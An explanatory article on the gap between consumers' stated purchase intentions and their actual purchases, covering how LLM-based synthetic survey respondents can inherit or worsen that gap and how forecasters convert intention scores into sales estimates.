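# The gap between what consumers say and what they buy, and whether synthetic respondents inherit or worsen it

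## What consumer surveys ask and what a synthetic respondent is

A concept test is a survey that describes a possible product and asks people whether they would buy it. Companies run concept tests to estimate sales before they spend heavily on development. But people's purchases differ from their answers, a discrepancy researchers have studied since the 1950s. In the last few years, some companies have begun putting the same questions to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with instructions to answer as consumers would. These synthetic respondents reply within minutes and cost a fraction of what a human panel does. Their value for a sales forecast depends on both how closely their answers match human answers and how closely human answers match purchases.

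### A concept test and the decision behind it

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) includes a sample product concept that Maier, Rismal and colleagues invented to resemble the confidential ones they had studied. It is a single slide for AuraFoam, a body wash with fragrance capsules for different moods: citrus and ginger to energise, lavender and cedar to calm, eucalyptus and mint to focus. The slide also lists a sulphate-free formula and recycled packaging. In the real surveys, people looked at a slide like this one and then rated how likely they were to buy the product.

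Their answer is a purchase intention. In *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, Morwitz (2012) describes the usual five-point scale, which runs from 5 ("definitely will buy") through 4 ("probably will buy") and 3 ("may or may not buy") down to 1 ("definitely will not buy"). Her version of the question also names a period, such as the next six months. The practice is very common. In a 1989 study she cites, between 70 and 90 percent of research suppliers' clients regularly measured and used purchase intentions.

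Managers often add up the people who chose 4 or 5 to get the top-two-box score. They then use past experience or an industry rule of thumb to turn the score into expected purchases, according to Klink and Athaide (2006), in *An Illustration of Potential Sources of Concept-Test Error*. Such a rule assumes a conversion rate, the share of people giving a certain answer who go on to buy. The company then decides whether to take the product to the next stage or drop it, and can err by developing a product that will fail or by dropping one that would have sold.

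### The say-do gap and its neighbours

The say-do gap is the difference between what people say they will buy and what they buy. Economists draw the same contrast between stated preference, inferred from answers to questions, and revealed preference, inferred from actual choices. Morwitz gives the example of people who plan to replace their car within six months. Some lose their job or face a major house repair and keep the old car. Less often, people buy without having planned to, as when someone has an accident and needs a car right away.

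The attitude-behaviour gap is the difference between what people value and what they do. Suppose a shopper worries about plastic waste and likes AuraFoam's recycled packaging, but tells the interviewer that she probably won't buy it because it costs too much. If she then doesn't buy it, her behaviour departs from her attitude but matches her stated intention, so there is no intention-behaviour gap. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Klink and Athaide point out that academic studies often average answers about liking with answers about buying, although purchase intention tracks behaviour more closely than liking does.

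People can misremember their past purchases. Numerator's *New Research Finds ~70% of Consumers Misreport Purchase Habits in Surveys* (2025), a press release from a company that sells purchase data, reports a survey of more than 1,000 verified buyers in each of 40 product categories. It found that 33 percent recalled their purchases accurately across all the measures, and 27 percent got the date of their last purchase right. Some studies of the say-do gap compare intentions with self-reported purchases, so they mix errors in predicting purchases with errors in remembering them.

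Hypothetical bias is the part of the say-do gap that arises because the respondent's choice has no real consequence, such as having to pay. The driver who loses her job after the interview adds to the say-do gap but not to hypothetical bias. Researchers can isolate the bias by giving two groups the same choice and making only one of them pay for what it picks. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, collected more than thirty definitions of the term, several of which cover the whole say-do gap. They also found that 39 studies had used a more realistic laboratory or survey setting as the benchmark, while only 7 had used choices observed in ordinary life. So a measurement of hypothetical bias usually doesn't measure the say-do gap.

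### How to make a synthetic respondent

A synthetic respondent is a language model instructed to answer a survey as a particular consumer would. Maier and colleagues made one for each human in their surveys. They first gave the model a persona, a description of the consumer it had to play, which listed the person's age, gender and location and, where the survey had recorded them, income and ethnicity. They told the model that it was taking part in a product survey as this person and should reply briefly. They then showed it the concept slide as an image and asked how likely it was to buy the product.

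The obvious next step is to ask for a number from 1 to 5. When Maier and colleagues did so, the models nearly always answered 3. They therefore let the model reply in its own words and converted the words into a rating afterwards. For the conversion they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each reply with five reference statements, one for each point of the scale. If γ(r) is the similarity between the reply and statement r, and γ(min) is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability that the reply counts as rating r is

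p(r) = [γ(r) − γ(min)] / Σₖ [γ(k) − γ(min)]

In an invented example, the reply "I'd probably buy it" has similarities of 0.40, 0.44, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.56 to the statements for ratings 1 to 5. Subtracting 0.40 from each and dividing the results by their total, 0.48, gives probabilities of 0, 8, 21, 38 and 33 percent. This turns the reply into a distribution of ratings with a mean of about 4 and about 71 percent of the probability in the top two boxes (ratings 4 and 5).

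The last step is to pool the replies. Maier and colleagues drew two replies from each persona and averaged each reply's conversion over six differently worded sets of reference statements. The average over all the personas is the synthetic panel's result, and an analyst can calculate a mean or a top-two-box score from it, as with a human survey. Maier and colleagues ran the procedure on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, and compared its results with human survey answers, not with purchases. They work for PyMC Labs, which developed the method, and for the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive.

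### Personas, twins and further training

A persona like the one above contains a few demographic facts. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, call this a coarse representation because it mostly describes a segment of people. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or records. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published a data set for building twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. J. S. Park and colleagues, whose work Kinzinger and Hartmann also discuss, used transcripts of two-hour interviews. A demanding test of a twin is to ask it and the real person the same new question and compare their answers. Analysts can also combine twins into any customer segment later, but they can't split a demographic persona into individuals.

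Both of these change only the text that the language model receives. The alternative is to train the model further, which changes its internal parameters. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe one such model, Centaur, which Binz and colleagues trained on more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments. *Large Behavior Model* (Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes another, trained on about 160,000 retail transactions by 1,500 customers. The researchers, who work for the company Amity, chose transactions partly because stated preferences often differ from revealed ones. The choice matters because training on transactions pulls a model towards what people buy, while training on survey answers pulls it towards what they say.

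The three kinds overlap. The Amity model also receives a profile of the individual customer's past purchases, which makes it a digital twin as well. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) built synthetic shoppers by summarising household purchase records in the persona, without any further training. (Kim and Baek work for the company Intellicia.) When a vendor offers "digital twins", it is therefore useful to find out what the prompt contains and what data, if any, the vendor used to train the model further.

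### Splitting the error in two

Let B be the share of people who buy the product, S the share of humans who say they will, and L the share of synthetic respondents who say so. All three must refer to the same product, population and period, and "say they will" must mean the same thing for humans and models, for instance an answer of 4 or 5. Then

L − B = (L − S) + (S − B)

The first bracket is the replication error, the difference between a synthetic panel's answer and a human panel's answer to the same question. The second is the say-do gap. The equation holds however consumers or models behave, because S cancels out. It is useful because the two brackets require different evidence.

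Suppose that 60 percent of a human panel say they will buy a product and 20 percent do. Three synthetic panels might look like this:

| Synthetic panel, L | Replication error, L − S | Say-do gap, S − B | Total error, L − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| 70% | +10 points | 40 points | 50 points |
| 45% | −15 points | 40 points | 25 points |

The 60 percent panel matches the human survey exactly and so inherits its full 40-point error. The 70 percent panel widens the error to 50 points. A study that compared synthetic answers only with human answers would rate the 60 percent panel as perfectly accurate. Most studies have made roughly that comparison. Kim and colleagues note that researchers have validated synthetic respondents against surveys and controlled experiments, but rarely against store purchase records.

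The 45 percent panel matches the human survey least well but comes closest to sales. There may be a good reason, such as training on purchase records, or the panel's error may just happen to offset the say-do gap. Suppose that for the next product 30 percent of humans say they will buy and 25 percent do. If the panel again falls 15 points below the human survey, it will predict 15 percent, which is 10 points too low.

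A forecaster cannot distinguish luck from skill using the result for one product. Doing so takes a calibration sample, which is a set of people whose survey answers and later purchases are both on file, and a backtest, which tries the method on past cases without giving it their outcomes. Even then, the record is skewed toward concepts that scored well, because a company that drops a concept after a poor score never learns how it would have sold.

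Replication error can arise because a panel contains the wrong people or because it gives the wrong answers for the right people, a distinction Tigre and Souto (2026) draw in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*. The 70 percent panel could have either fault. Suppose half of the real customers are young and urban, and in the human survey 80 percent of them say they will buy, against 40 percent of everyone else, which makes 60 percent overall. If three quarters of the personas are young and urban and each group answers as its human counterpart does, the panel gives 70 percent, and reweighting the groups brings it back to 60. If the mix is right but the groups answer 90 and 50 percent, the panel also gives 70, and reweighting the groups to their true shares changes nothing because they already match. Detecting the second fault requires human answers for comparison. Correcting either fault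 still leaves the 40-point gap between the share of people who say they will buy and the share who do.

### Level and rank

Every figure in the table is a level, a percentage that is meant to be accurate on its own. Often a company only wants to know which of several concepts is the most promising. Suppose human panels give three concepts 60, 50 and 40 percent. A synthetic panel that gives them 45, 35 and 25 ranks them correctly, though every level is wrong. A panel that gives them 50, 40 and 60 has the correct average but picks the wrong winner. A panel needs to be tested on both correlation and averages, because a constant shift doesn't affect correlation, the usual measure of agreement in ranking studies, and comparing averages doesn't detect errors in order.

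Maier and colleagues found both failures. Across their 57 concepts, the human ratings averaged 4.0. GPT-4o, when asked directly for a number, averaged about 3.0, but its scores correlated with the human scores at about 80 percent of the highest value that noise in the human data allowed. They estimated that ceiling by splitting each human panel in half and correlating the halves. Gemini 2.0 Flash, replying in words but without a persona, showed the opposite failure. Its average was close to 4.0 and its spread of ratings closely resembled the human spread, but its correlation reached only 50 percent of the ceiling with the most favourable set of reference statements, and about 16 percent when averaged over all six sets.

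Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, propose an explanation for how synthetic answers can get levels wrong but rankings right. They treat a human answer as the sum of what is typical for people with that profile and something particular to the individual. In their account, a synthetic answer contains a version of the typical part, shifted up or down by an amount that depends on the model, and almost none of the individual part. A constant shift makes the level wrong but cancels out when groups are compared, so rankings and group contrasts can hold even though individual answers are wrong. Their evidence comes from European Social Survey attitude questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since replaced. Florès is also affiliated with FlashInsight. Attitude questions cannot show whether the shift stays constant from one product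 to the next.

Which test matters more depends on the decision. Adriana Rocha, who has founded companies in this field, writes in Research World's *Synthetic Consumers Are Not Fake Humans* that she would use synthetic consumers to cut a hundred concepts to ten before turning to real people, but not to forecast sales volume. A decent ranking is enough to narrow the list, but deciding how many bottles of AuraFoam to make requires an estimate of total demand.

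Synthetic respondents that correctly reproduce the human ranking of products may still put them in the wrong order for sales. Ipsos, which sells concept tests, warns in *New Concepts Benefit From Wider Testing* that a good purchase-intention score at $19.99 is usually not a good score at $5.99. The say-do gap therefore varies by product, and where it varies enough, the concept with the highest stated purchase intention is not the best seller.

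## How far purchases depart from stated intentions, and why

### How many planned purchases happen

Late in 1989, researchers asked 1,000 households whether they intended to buy a car within twelve months, and 95 said yes. A year later, 42 of those 95 reported that they had bought one, as did 9 of the 905 that had said no. In *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, Sun and Morwitz (2010) analysed these answers together with a 1987 survey of 1,105 households about personal computers, which separated people who planned to buy within six months from those who planned to buy in months seven to twelve.

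| Stated plan | Households | Bought within the year | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, within 12 months | 95 | 42 | 44% |
| No car | 905 | 9 | 1% |
| Computer, within 6 months | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Computer, in months 7 to 12 | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| No computer | 855 | 13 | 2% |

In both surveys, nearly twice as many households planned a purchase as made one. About 9.5 percent planned to buy a car and 5.1 percent did. For computers, the figures were about 23 and 12 percent. (Sun and Morwitz also give figures of 15.3 and 5.7 percent for computers "within a year", but according to their table these cover only months seven to twelve.) The purchases are self-reported, but few households are likely to forget buying a car.

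Psychologists usually summarise the relationship between intentions and behaviour as a correlation. Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw (1988) pooled earlier studies of 87 behaviours, not all of them purchases, and found an average correlation of .53. The correlations varied widely. Sun and Morwitz give 95 percent limits of .15 and .92, so a forecaster has little reason to expect .53 for any particular product.

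A correlation between intentions and purchases doesn't measure the size of the say-do gap. In the car survey, the correlation was about .58, slightly above the average, even though plans outnumbered purchases by 86 percent. It was that high because the plans identified likely buyers well. Households with a plan were about 44 times as likely to buy as households without one.

Intentions can still improve a forecast. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) compared four ways of forecasting from intentions with a simple extrapolation of past sales. All four were more accurate for each of the four products studied, and averaging them cut the error by about a third relative to extrapolation. An earlier study had found the opposite. These were existing products, however, and a company testing a new concept has no past sales to extrapolate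 from.

### Purchases by people who had no plan

People also buy things they said they wouldn't, although the say-do gap is often described as exaggeration. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, concluded that households reporting no plan to buy made most purchases of durable goods such as cars and appliances. These households also accounted for most of the change in purchases over time, so buying-intention surveys couldn't detect that change.

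In the 1989 car survey, by contrast, households without a plan made only 9 of the 51 purchases. That share depends heavily on how often these households buy, because there are so many of them. If 5 percent of the 905 had bought a car instead of 1 percent, they would have made about 45 purchases, more than the 42 made by households with a plan. Juster's households also bought cars far more often, 17 percent of them within six months, so the two surveys were probably not counting the same kinds of purchase. His finding shows only that unplanned purchases can be the majority.

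Juster explained the gap by treating a stated intention as a judgment of probability. Suppose that ten of 100 households each have a 60 percent chance of buying a car this year, and the other ninety each have a 10 percent chance. Asked whether they plan to buy, the ten say yes and the ninety say no. On average, six of the ten will buy, and so will nine of the ninety. Most purchases come from households without a plan, and total purchases (15) exceed stated plans (10), even though every household judged its own chances perfectly. If the ninety each had a 2 percent chance instead, there would be about eight purchases, and the same ten plans would seem to overstate demand. Some of the gap between intentions and purchases therefore comes from recording a probability as a yes or a no.

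To test this idea, Juster worked with the US Census Bureau, which in July 1964 went back to some 800 households that had just answered its regular survey of buying intentions. Interviewers asked how likely it was that someone in the family would buy a car, on a scale from 0 ("no chance, almost no chance") to 10 ("certain, practically certain"), with odds printed beside each point. In January 1965 they asked what the household had bought. Purchase rates varied systematically with the stated chance, even among households that had given the same answer about their plans, but whether a household had reported a plan made no systematic difference once the stated chance was the same. The tenth of the sample who had answered "don't know" about their plans were all able to give a probability.

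On average, the households put their chance of buying a car within six months at 12 percent, but Juster found that 17 percent bought one. Purchases exceeded expectations even though strikes that autumn made new cars scarce. In an earlier pilot, a non-random sample of 192 households in a Detroit suburb also guessed too low, with a stated chance of 17 percent and a purchase rate of 22 percent.

For appliances, the result depended on what probability Juster assigned to the answer "no chance." People had probably overestimated their purchases if he assigned it 2.5 percent, but they had underestimated them if he assigned it zero. This small difference reversed the result because so many households chose that answer. Concept tests have the same weakness, because a top-two-box score leaves out everyone who answers 1, 2 or 3 and buys anyway.

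### Answers that overstate the intention

According to Sun and Morwitz, the gap arises because people misreport their intentions, change them after the survey, or keep them but never act on them.

Respondents may misreport their intentions to make themselves look good or to avoid the effort of working out an answer. In the second case, they may agree with whatever the question suggests, take the first option that seems reasonable or answer at random. Sun and Morwitz estimated that a respondent had a 4.8 percent chance of overstating an intention to buy a car. For computers, the chance of wrongly claiming a plan to buy was 3.9 percent for the first six months and 13.3 percent for months seven to twelve. They attribute the difference to computers being new and socially desirable in the 1980s. More educated respondents were less likely to overstate their intentions.

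In the 1988 sample of 2,000 households from which Sun and Morwitz derived the car figure, 9.9 percent reported a plan to buy and 5.0 percent bought. By a rough calculation, removing the plans estimated to be overstated leaves slightly more than 5 percent who meant what they said, almost the same as the share who bought. Misreporting could therefore account for nearly all of the excess of plans over purchases, with changed and abandoned plans mainly affecting which households bought. The calculation depends on a model that allows people to overstate their plans but never to understate them, and Sun and Morwitz don't present the model as a description of how people arrive at their answers.

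### What people say they would pay

People also overstate what they would buy because a survey answer doesn't commit them to spending money, an effect called hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies that measured both what people said they would pay for a product and what they would pay when they actually had to.

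Researchers often use a lottery to get the binding figure. The participant names the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy the product at that price; otherwise, she can't buy it. Her figure determines whether she buys but not how much she pays, so she gains nothing by overstating or understating it.

On average, people said they would pay 21 percent more than they actually would. In 16 of the 115 comparisons, the hypothetical figure was lower than the real one. Schmidt and Bijmolt had already dropped two extreme results in which the two figures differed by a factor of eight or nine.

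The size of the bias depended on the product and on how researchers asked. For everyday goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts an overstatement of 9 percent when researchers ask directly for a price and 19 percent when they infer it from choices among products with different features and prices. For specialty goods, which people put real effort into finding, the predictions are 28 and 40 percent. These results contradict pricing textbooks, which recommend the indirect method because it resembles shopping. The bias was no larger for innovations than for established products. It was smaller in student samples, and the model predicts a 2 percent understatement when researchers ask students directly about everyday goods.

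When shoppers overstate their willingness to pay by 21 percent, the forecast number of buyers may be inflated by far more than 21 percent or not at all, depending on the price. Consider five shoppers whose true limits for a bottle of body wash are $4.00, $4.50, $5.00, $5.50 and $6.00. If each overstates by 21 percent, they report limits of about $4.84, $5.45, $6.05, $6.66 and $7.26. At a price of $5.99, three of them appear willing to buy but only one is, so the forecast is triple the true number. At $3.99, all five appear willing and all five are, so the forecast is correct. This is one way the say-do gap can vary between products whose customers exaggerate equally.

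Choice experiments, in which people pick among several products or decline them all, give more mixed results. Haghani and colleagues found 18 such studies of consumer goods, mostly food and drink, and 11 of them reported strong bias. Eight of those 11 had included an option to buy nothing, or something equivalent, so offering that option does not reliably prevent the bias.

In two of the food experiments, people making hypothetical choices exaggerated how often they would buy a product at all, but not how much more they would pay for a better version. Lusk and Schroeder found this with beef steak, and Alfnes and colleagues found it with salmon. If this pattern holds more widely, hypothetical surveys distort the choice between buying and not buying more than the choice between versions of a product. Concept tests would then be exposed to the larger distortion, because a purchase-intention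 question is about whether to buy at all.

Haghani and colleagues' review also covers fields in which the bias is weak or reversed. Seven of ten studies of health choices found little or none. In transport, nearly every study found bias, but several found that people understated how much they valued a shorter journey. In one laboratory experiment, people valued avoiding an unexpected wait 30 percent less when the wait was imaginary than when they had to sit through it. People can fail to imagine an annoyance as well as a bill, so forecasters can't safely assume that every hypothetical answer is too favourable to the product. Answers about a time-saving product may be too pessimistic.

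### Goods people like to be seen favouring

Sustainable products are the standard example of the say-do gap, and respondents have an obvious reason to exaggerate about them, since they can appear responsible without paying. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2012), one of the studies that Haghani and colleagues review, tested this by offering people choices involving a donation to a wildlife campaign and choices involving a voucher for themselves. The choices were binding for some participants and hypothetical for others. Hypothetical answers were significantly too high for the wildlife campaign, but not for the voucher.

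Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter suggest that people value a good self-image, and a hypothetical donation lets them have it without spending any money. They add that even the binding choices may be too generous, because people in an experiment about a good cause enjoy feeling that they are contributing to it. If so, the experiment understates the gap between stated intentions and ordinary shopping. Taylor and colleagues (2010) likewise found no significant bias for a private good but a clear bias for a public good, planting trees in public spaces.

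A sustainable body wash benefits both the buyer, who gets clean, and everyone else, who gets less plastic waste. In an experiment on food additives by Aoki and colleagues (2010), information about health risks had more influence on hypothetical choices, and information about taste had more influence when participants had to buy the food and eat it. By analogy, AuraFoam's recycled packaging and sulphate-free formula might raise its survey score more than its sales, while its scent might raise its sales more than its survey score.

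All of these experiments used binding choices as the benchmark. Araña and León (2013) used real market shares instead, and tried to predict them with a choice experiment on preferences about corporate social responsibility. The predictions were very accurate at first, but over time the real shares moved in ways that the survey data could not reproduce.

That result is evidence against the idea that people's answers about virtuous products are worthless. But it is a limited test, because market shares only describe how sales divide among competitors. If respondents had exaggerated their purchases from every company by the same proportion, the predicted shares would still have been right, but the predicted volume would have been too high. To measure the gap for a sustainable product, a study needs both stated intentions and till receipts from the same people.

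### Plans that change and plans that fail

Even an honest and accurate answer describes only what a person intends on the day of the survey, and later events can change what they buy. Sun and Morwitz give the example of a manufacturer that cuts computer prices by 30 percent a few months after asking people about their plans, so that sales exceed the stated intentions. Morwitz lists changes that can push purchases below intentions, such as a delayed launch, disappointing quality ratings or a rise in interest rates.

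Sun and Morwitz could observe two such changes in the computer survey. Households that bought a car after the survey, or moved from living with relatives to renting or from renting to owning, became slightly less likely to buy a computer, presumably because they had less money to spare. But the data didn't cover changes in prices, advertising or competing products, which probably matter most to a company, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from people changing their minds.

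Other people still want the product when the time comes but don't buy it. The shop may have run out, or finding the right model may take more effort than they expected. Sun and Morwitz estimated a correlation between true intention and purchase of .74 for cars and .54 for computers, after allowing for misreporting and for the changes they could observe. The shortfall from 1 includes every influence on the purchase that the researchers didn't record, so it can't all be attributed to people failing to follow through.

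Alexander (2008) looked at follow-through more directly, in three field studies that compared really new products with improved versions of familiar ones. People formed fewer long-term intentions to buy the really new products and carried out those intentions less often, and the difference in follow-through grew over time. This is probably partly because people who intended to buy a familiar kind of product were more likely to have decided when, where and how they would do it, which psychologists call forming an implementation intention. Someone who likes the idea of a home robot may not know where to buy one, whereas someone who wants an improved version of a familiar grocery product can find it in the usual aisle.

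### When intentions predict well

Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997), in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, set out to identify the factors that make intentions more or less accurate. The version they published in 2007 includes a pooled correlation for durable goods, which Sun and Morwitz put at .76, well above the .53 for behaviour in general. Many households consider large purchases such as cars and refrigerators in advance, so surveys have more of a plan to pick up.

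The relationship between stated intentions and purchases differs between durable goods and packaged goods like AuraFoam. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, re-analysed several data sets and found that the relationship was linear for durable goods, but that for branded packaged goods the slope changed at a threshold. For packaged goods, a move from 2 to 3 on the intention scale may therefore correspond to a quite different change in sales than a move from 4 to 5, yet an average score treats the two as equal. Kalwani and Silk also suspected that answers about the two types of product contain different kinds of systematic error. If so, a conversion rate estimated for refrigerators would not suit shampoo.

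Intentions also predict purchases better over a short period. In the computer survey, 72 percent of the households that planned to buy within six months had bought one by the end of the year, compared with 38 percent of those that planned to buy later. This slightly exaggerates the difference, because the early planners had more time to buy if they were late, but 62 percent of them bought within the six months they had planned. Concept tests are at a disadvantage because the product may be a year or more from going on sale.

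These patterns and Alexander's findings suggest that intentions best predict purchases when the product is familiar, expensive and something the respondent can buy soon. Many concept tests are about cheap products that don't exist yet, so it is risky to use the respectable correlations from studies of cars to reassure a client who sells snacks or soap.

### How asking changes buying

All the figures so far comparing intentions with later purchases come from people who had answered a survey, and answering can change what people buy. Sun and Morwitz cite two studies, by Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) and by Borle and colleagues (2007), in which people who took an intentions survey became more likely to buy than similar people who had not. Researchers call this the mere-measurement effect. In the 1993 study it was weaker among people with more experience of the product, which implies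 it is strongest for unfamiliar products.

Asking people what they intend to buy can also strengthen the link between their intentions and their purchases, an effect called self-generated validity. Someone with a vague inclination towards a new car has to turn it into an answer, and may then follow that answer more closely than her original inclination. More of the people who lean towards buying then buy, and fewer of those who lean against it do, which can happen even if total purchases stay the same.

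The effect of asking people about their intentions is hard to measure because researchers don't know the intentions of people they haven't asked. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005), in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, therefore estimated those intentions. They used surveyed consumers' answers to work out how intentions related to other facts about those consumers, then used those facts to predict the "latent intentions" that both surveyed and unsurveyed consumers had held before any survey. The correlation between latent intentions and later purchases was 58 percent stronger among surveyed consumers than among similar unsurveyed consumers.

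As an illustration, if the 58 percent difference applied to the average correlation of .53, the correlation among people whom nobody had surveyed would be about .34. The share of the variation in behaviour that intentions account for, which is the square of the correlation, would fall from 28 percent to 11. The real correction will vary, because the 58 percent is itself an average and refers to estimated intentions, while the .53 refers to stated ones. Even so, studies that follow only the people they surveyed overstate how well intentions predict the behaviour of the wider market.

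The mere-measurement effect also makes the size of the gap harder to measure. If the survey prompted some of the 42 car purchases among the households with a plan, the true conversion rate is below 44 percent and the say-do gap is wider than it looks. In Juster's study, the gap could be narrower than it looks. Purchases exceeded the stated chances, which may be partly because interviewers had asked the households twice within days about buying a car and so encouraged some of them to buy. Neither study compared its households with others that nobody had interviewed, and Sun and Morwitz note that few studies do.

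A company that launches AuraFoam will sell it almost entirely to people who never saw the concept slide, but its calibration sample contains only people who answered a survey. To find out how far that sample's conversion rate applies to everyone else, the company would also need to track purchases by similar people it never surveyed.

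## How forecasters convert stated intentions into expected sales

A forecaster can correct for an error in stated intentions if it stays the same from one survey to the next. In Sun and Morwitz's 1988 car survey, 9.9 percent of households planned to buy and about half as many, 5.0 percent, did. Applying that ratio to the 9.5 percent who had plans a year later gives a forecast of 4.8 percent, close to the 5.1 percent who bought. The calculation also works for their computer surveys. In 1986, 21.5 percent of households planned a purchase and 12.2 percent made one. Applying that ratio to the 22.6 percent with plans in 1987 gives a forecast of 12.9 percent, and about 12 percent bought. The corrected forecast was off by less than 1 point, compared with more than 10 points for the uncorrected plans.

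### Three ways to ask the question

A yes-or-no question about plans divides households into two groups. Juster wrote the share of all households that buy, x, as

x = pr + (1 − p)s

where p is the share with a plan, r is the share of those households that buy, and s is the share of all other households that buy. The survey supplies only p, so the forecaster has to take r and s from earlier surveys. Suppose that 10 percent of households have a plan, half of them buy, and 5 percent of the rest buy too. Total purchases come to 9.5 percent. If s rises to 8 percent in a good year, purchases rise to 12.2 percent, although the number of plans hasn't changed. Juster concluded that a survey of plans forecasts well largely when p and s rise and fall together, because a change in plans then also signals a change in unplanned purchases.

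Wording also matters, because asking what people expect to buy, or how likely they are to buy it, can pick up purchases that a question about plans misses. People who buy a candy bar rarely plan it a month ahead, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, but they may know that they are likely to buy one. The five-point scale used in most concept tests measures likelihood and separates people who are sure they will buy from those who are only inclined to. The forecaster still has to decide how many purchases to expect from people who answer "probably".

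On Juster's 11-point scale, respondents give the probability that they will buy, so the average is already a forecast of the share who will. Suppose that of 100 households, 60 answer 0 (labelled as a 1 in 100 chance), 20 answer 2 (2 in 10), 10 answer 5 and 10 answer 8. The expected number of purchases is 0.6 + 4 + 5 + 8, or about 18. In Juster's experiment, the probabilities households gave explained about twice as much of the variation in car buying between them as their stated plans did. Day and colleagues also favoured the scale in 1991, based on two New Zealand studies and several earlier ones.

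The scale doesn't always perform so well. *Investigating the contextual requirements of the Juster Scale* (2006) reports considerable variation between studies, some of it apparently due to the context in which respondents saw the scale. *Are experts better than potential users*, a study of a new product, notes that the scale tends to over-predict in repertoire markets, where shoppers alternate between several brands. This may be because people judge each brand separately. If a shopper gives each of three brands a 60 percent chance of being her next body wash, her answers add up to 1.8 expected purchases, but she will make only one.

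Even a probability scale may need correcting. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, recommended asking for probabilities instead of a yes or a no, but also concluded that forecasters need a scale to convert stated intentions into true ones.

### One forecast, step by step

Forecasters usually convert answers on a five-point scale by multiplying the share of people who give each answer by that answer's conversion rate, then adding up the results. Suppose a concept test of AuraFoam produces the answers below, and the company has a conversion rate for each answer from earlier products. All the numbers are invented.

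| Answer | Share of respondents | Conversion rate | Expected buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely will buy | 20% | 0.75 | 15.0% |
| Probably will buy | 40% | 0.25 | 10.0% |
| May or may not buy | 25% | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| Probably will not buy | 10% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Definitely will not buy | 5% | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 28.1% |

The top-two-box score is 60 percent, more than twice the 28.1 percent who are expected to try the product. Treating the answers as evenly spaced probabilities (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0) would give an even higher estimate of 65 percent.

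The 28.1 percent applies to people who know that AuraFoam exists and can find it in a shop, whereas everyone in the survey saw the slide. If half the market knows the product and 60 percent can find it, and the two are independent, the forecast becomes

0.281 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.084

or 8.4 percent of the market.

Independence is a strong assumption here. If the company advertises mainly where shops stock the product, the people who know about it will tend to be the people who can find it. If everyone who knows AuraFoam can also find it, 14.1 percent of the market tries it. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, only 10 percent of the market can buy it and 2.8 percent tries it. The forecast can therefore vary fivefold even if the survey answers and conversion rates stay the same.

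The forecaster also needs to know how the company calculated its conversion rates. If it divided the number of buyers by the number of people who gave an answer, the rates are already lower because some of those people never saw the product on sale. Multiplying by awareness and availability would then count the same loss twice.

An error in one conversion rate changes the result in proportion to how many people gave the answer it applies to. Lowering the rate for "definitely" from 0.75 to 0.65 takes 2 points off the 28.1 percent, while lowering the rate for "probably" from 0.25 to 0.15 takes off 4.

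The trial rate covers only first purchases. In a market of 10 million households, a trial rate of 8.4 percent means about 840,000 first bottles, and the company needs a separate estimate of how many households will buy a second.

### Morrison's model

Donald Morrison's 1979 model explains the conversion rates that a table only lists, and most later models build on it. Each answer gets a score I, from 0 for "definitely not" to 1 for "definitely", and n is the number of steps between the lowest and highest answers, which is 4 for a five-point scale. Morrison assumed that each person has a true but unobserved probability of buying, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with shape parameters α and β and mean μ = α/(α + β).

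He treated the answer as a noisy reading of the true probability, as if the person had tossed a coin with that probability of heads n times and reported the share of heads. This makes the answers beta-binomial. The average true probability among people who give answer I is then

μ + [n/(n + α + β)] × (I − μ)

The fraction is less than 1, so the formula pulls every answer towards the average. Someone who says "definitely" is probably keen to buy, but part of such an extreme answer is likely to be noise.

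Two adjustments turn this into a purchase rate. After the survey, some event changes a person's true probability with a chance of ρ, and the new value is a fresh draw from the same distribution. A constant b then removes systematic error, such as a general tendency to overstate. The result is

P(buy | I) = μ + (1 − ρ) × [n/(n + α + β)] × (I − μ) − b

Suppose earlier concept tests gave α = 2.6, β = 1.4, ρ = 0.2 and b = 0.369. The conversion rates from "definitely" down to "definitely not" are then about 42, 32, 22, 12 and 2 percent. They are evenly spaced because the formula is linear. Applying them to the AuraFoam answers gives 28.1 percent, the same result as in the table.

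The two sets of rates can still rank products differently. Suppose a rival concept divides opinion, with answers of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 percent, from most to least favorable. The table's rates predict that 33.8 percent will try it, well ahead of AuraFoam, whereas the straight line predicts 26.6 percent, slightly behind AuraFoam. Which product the company launched would depend on which conversion it used.

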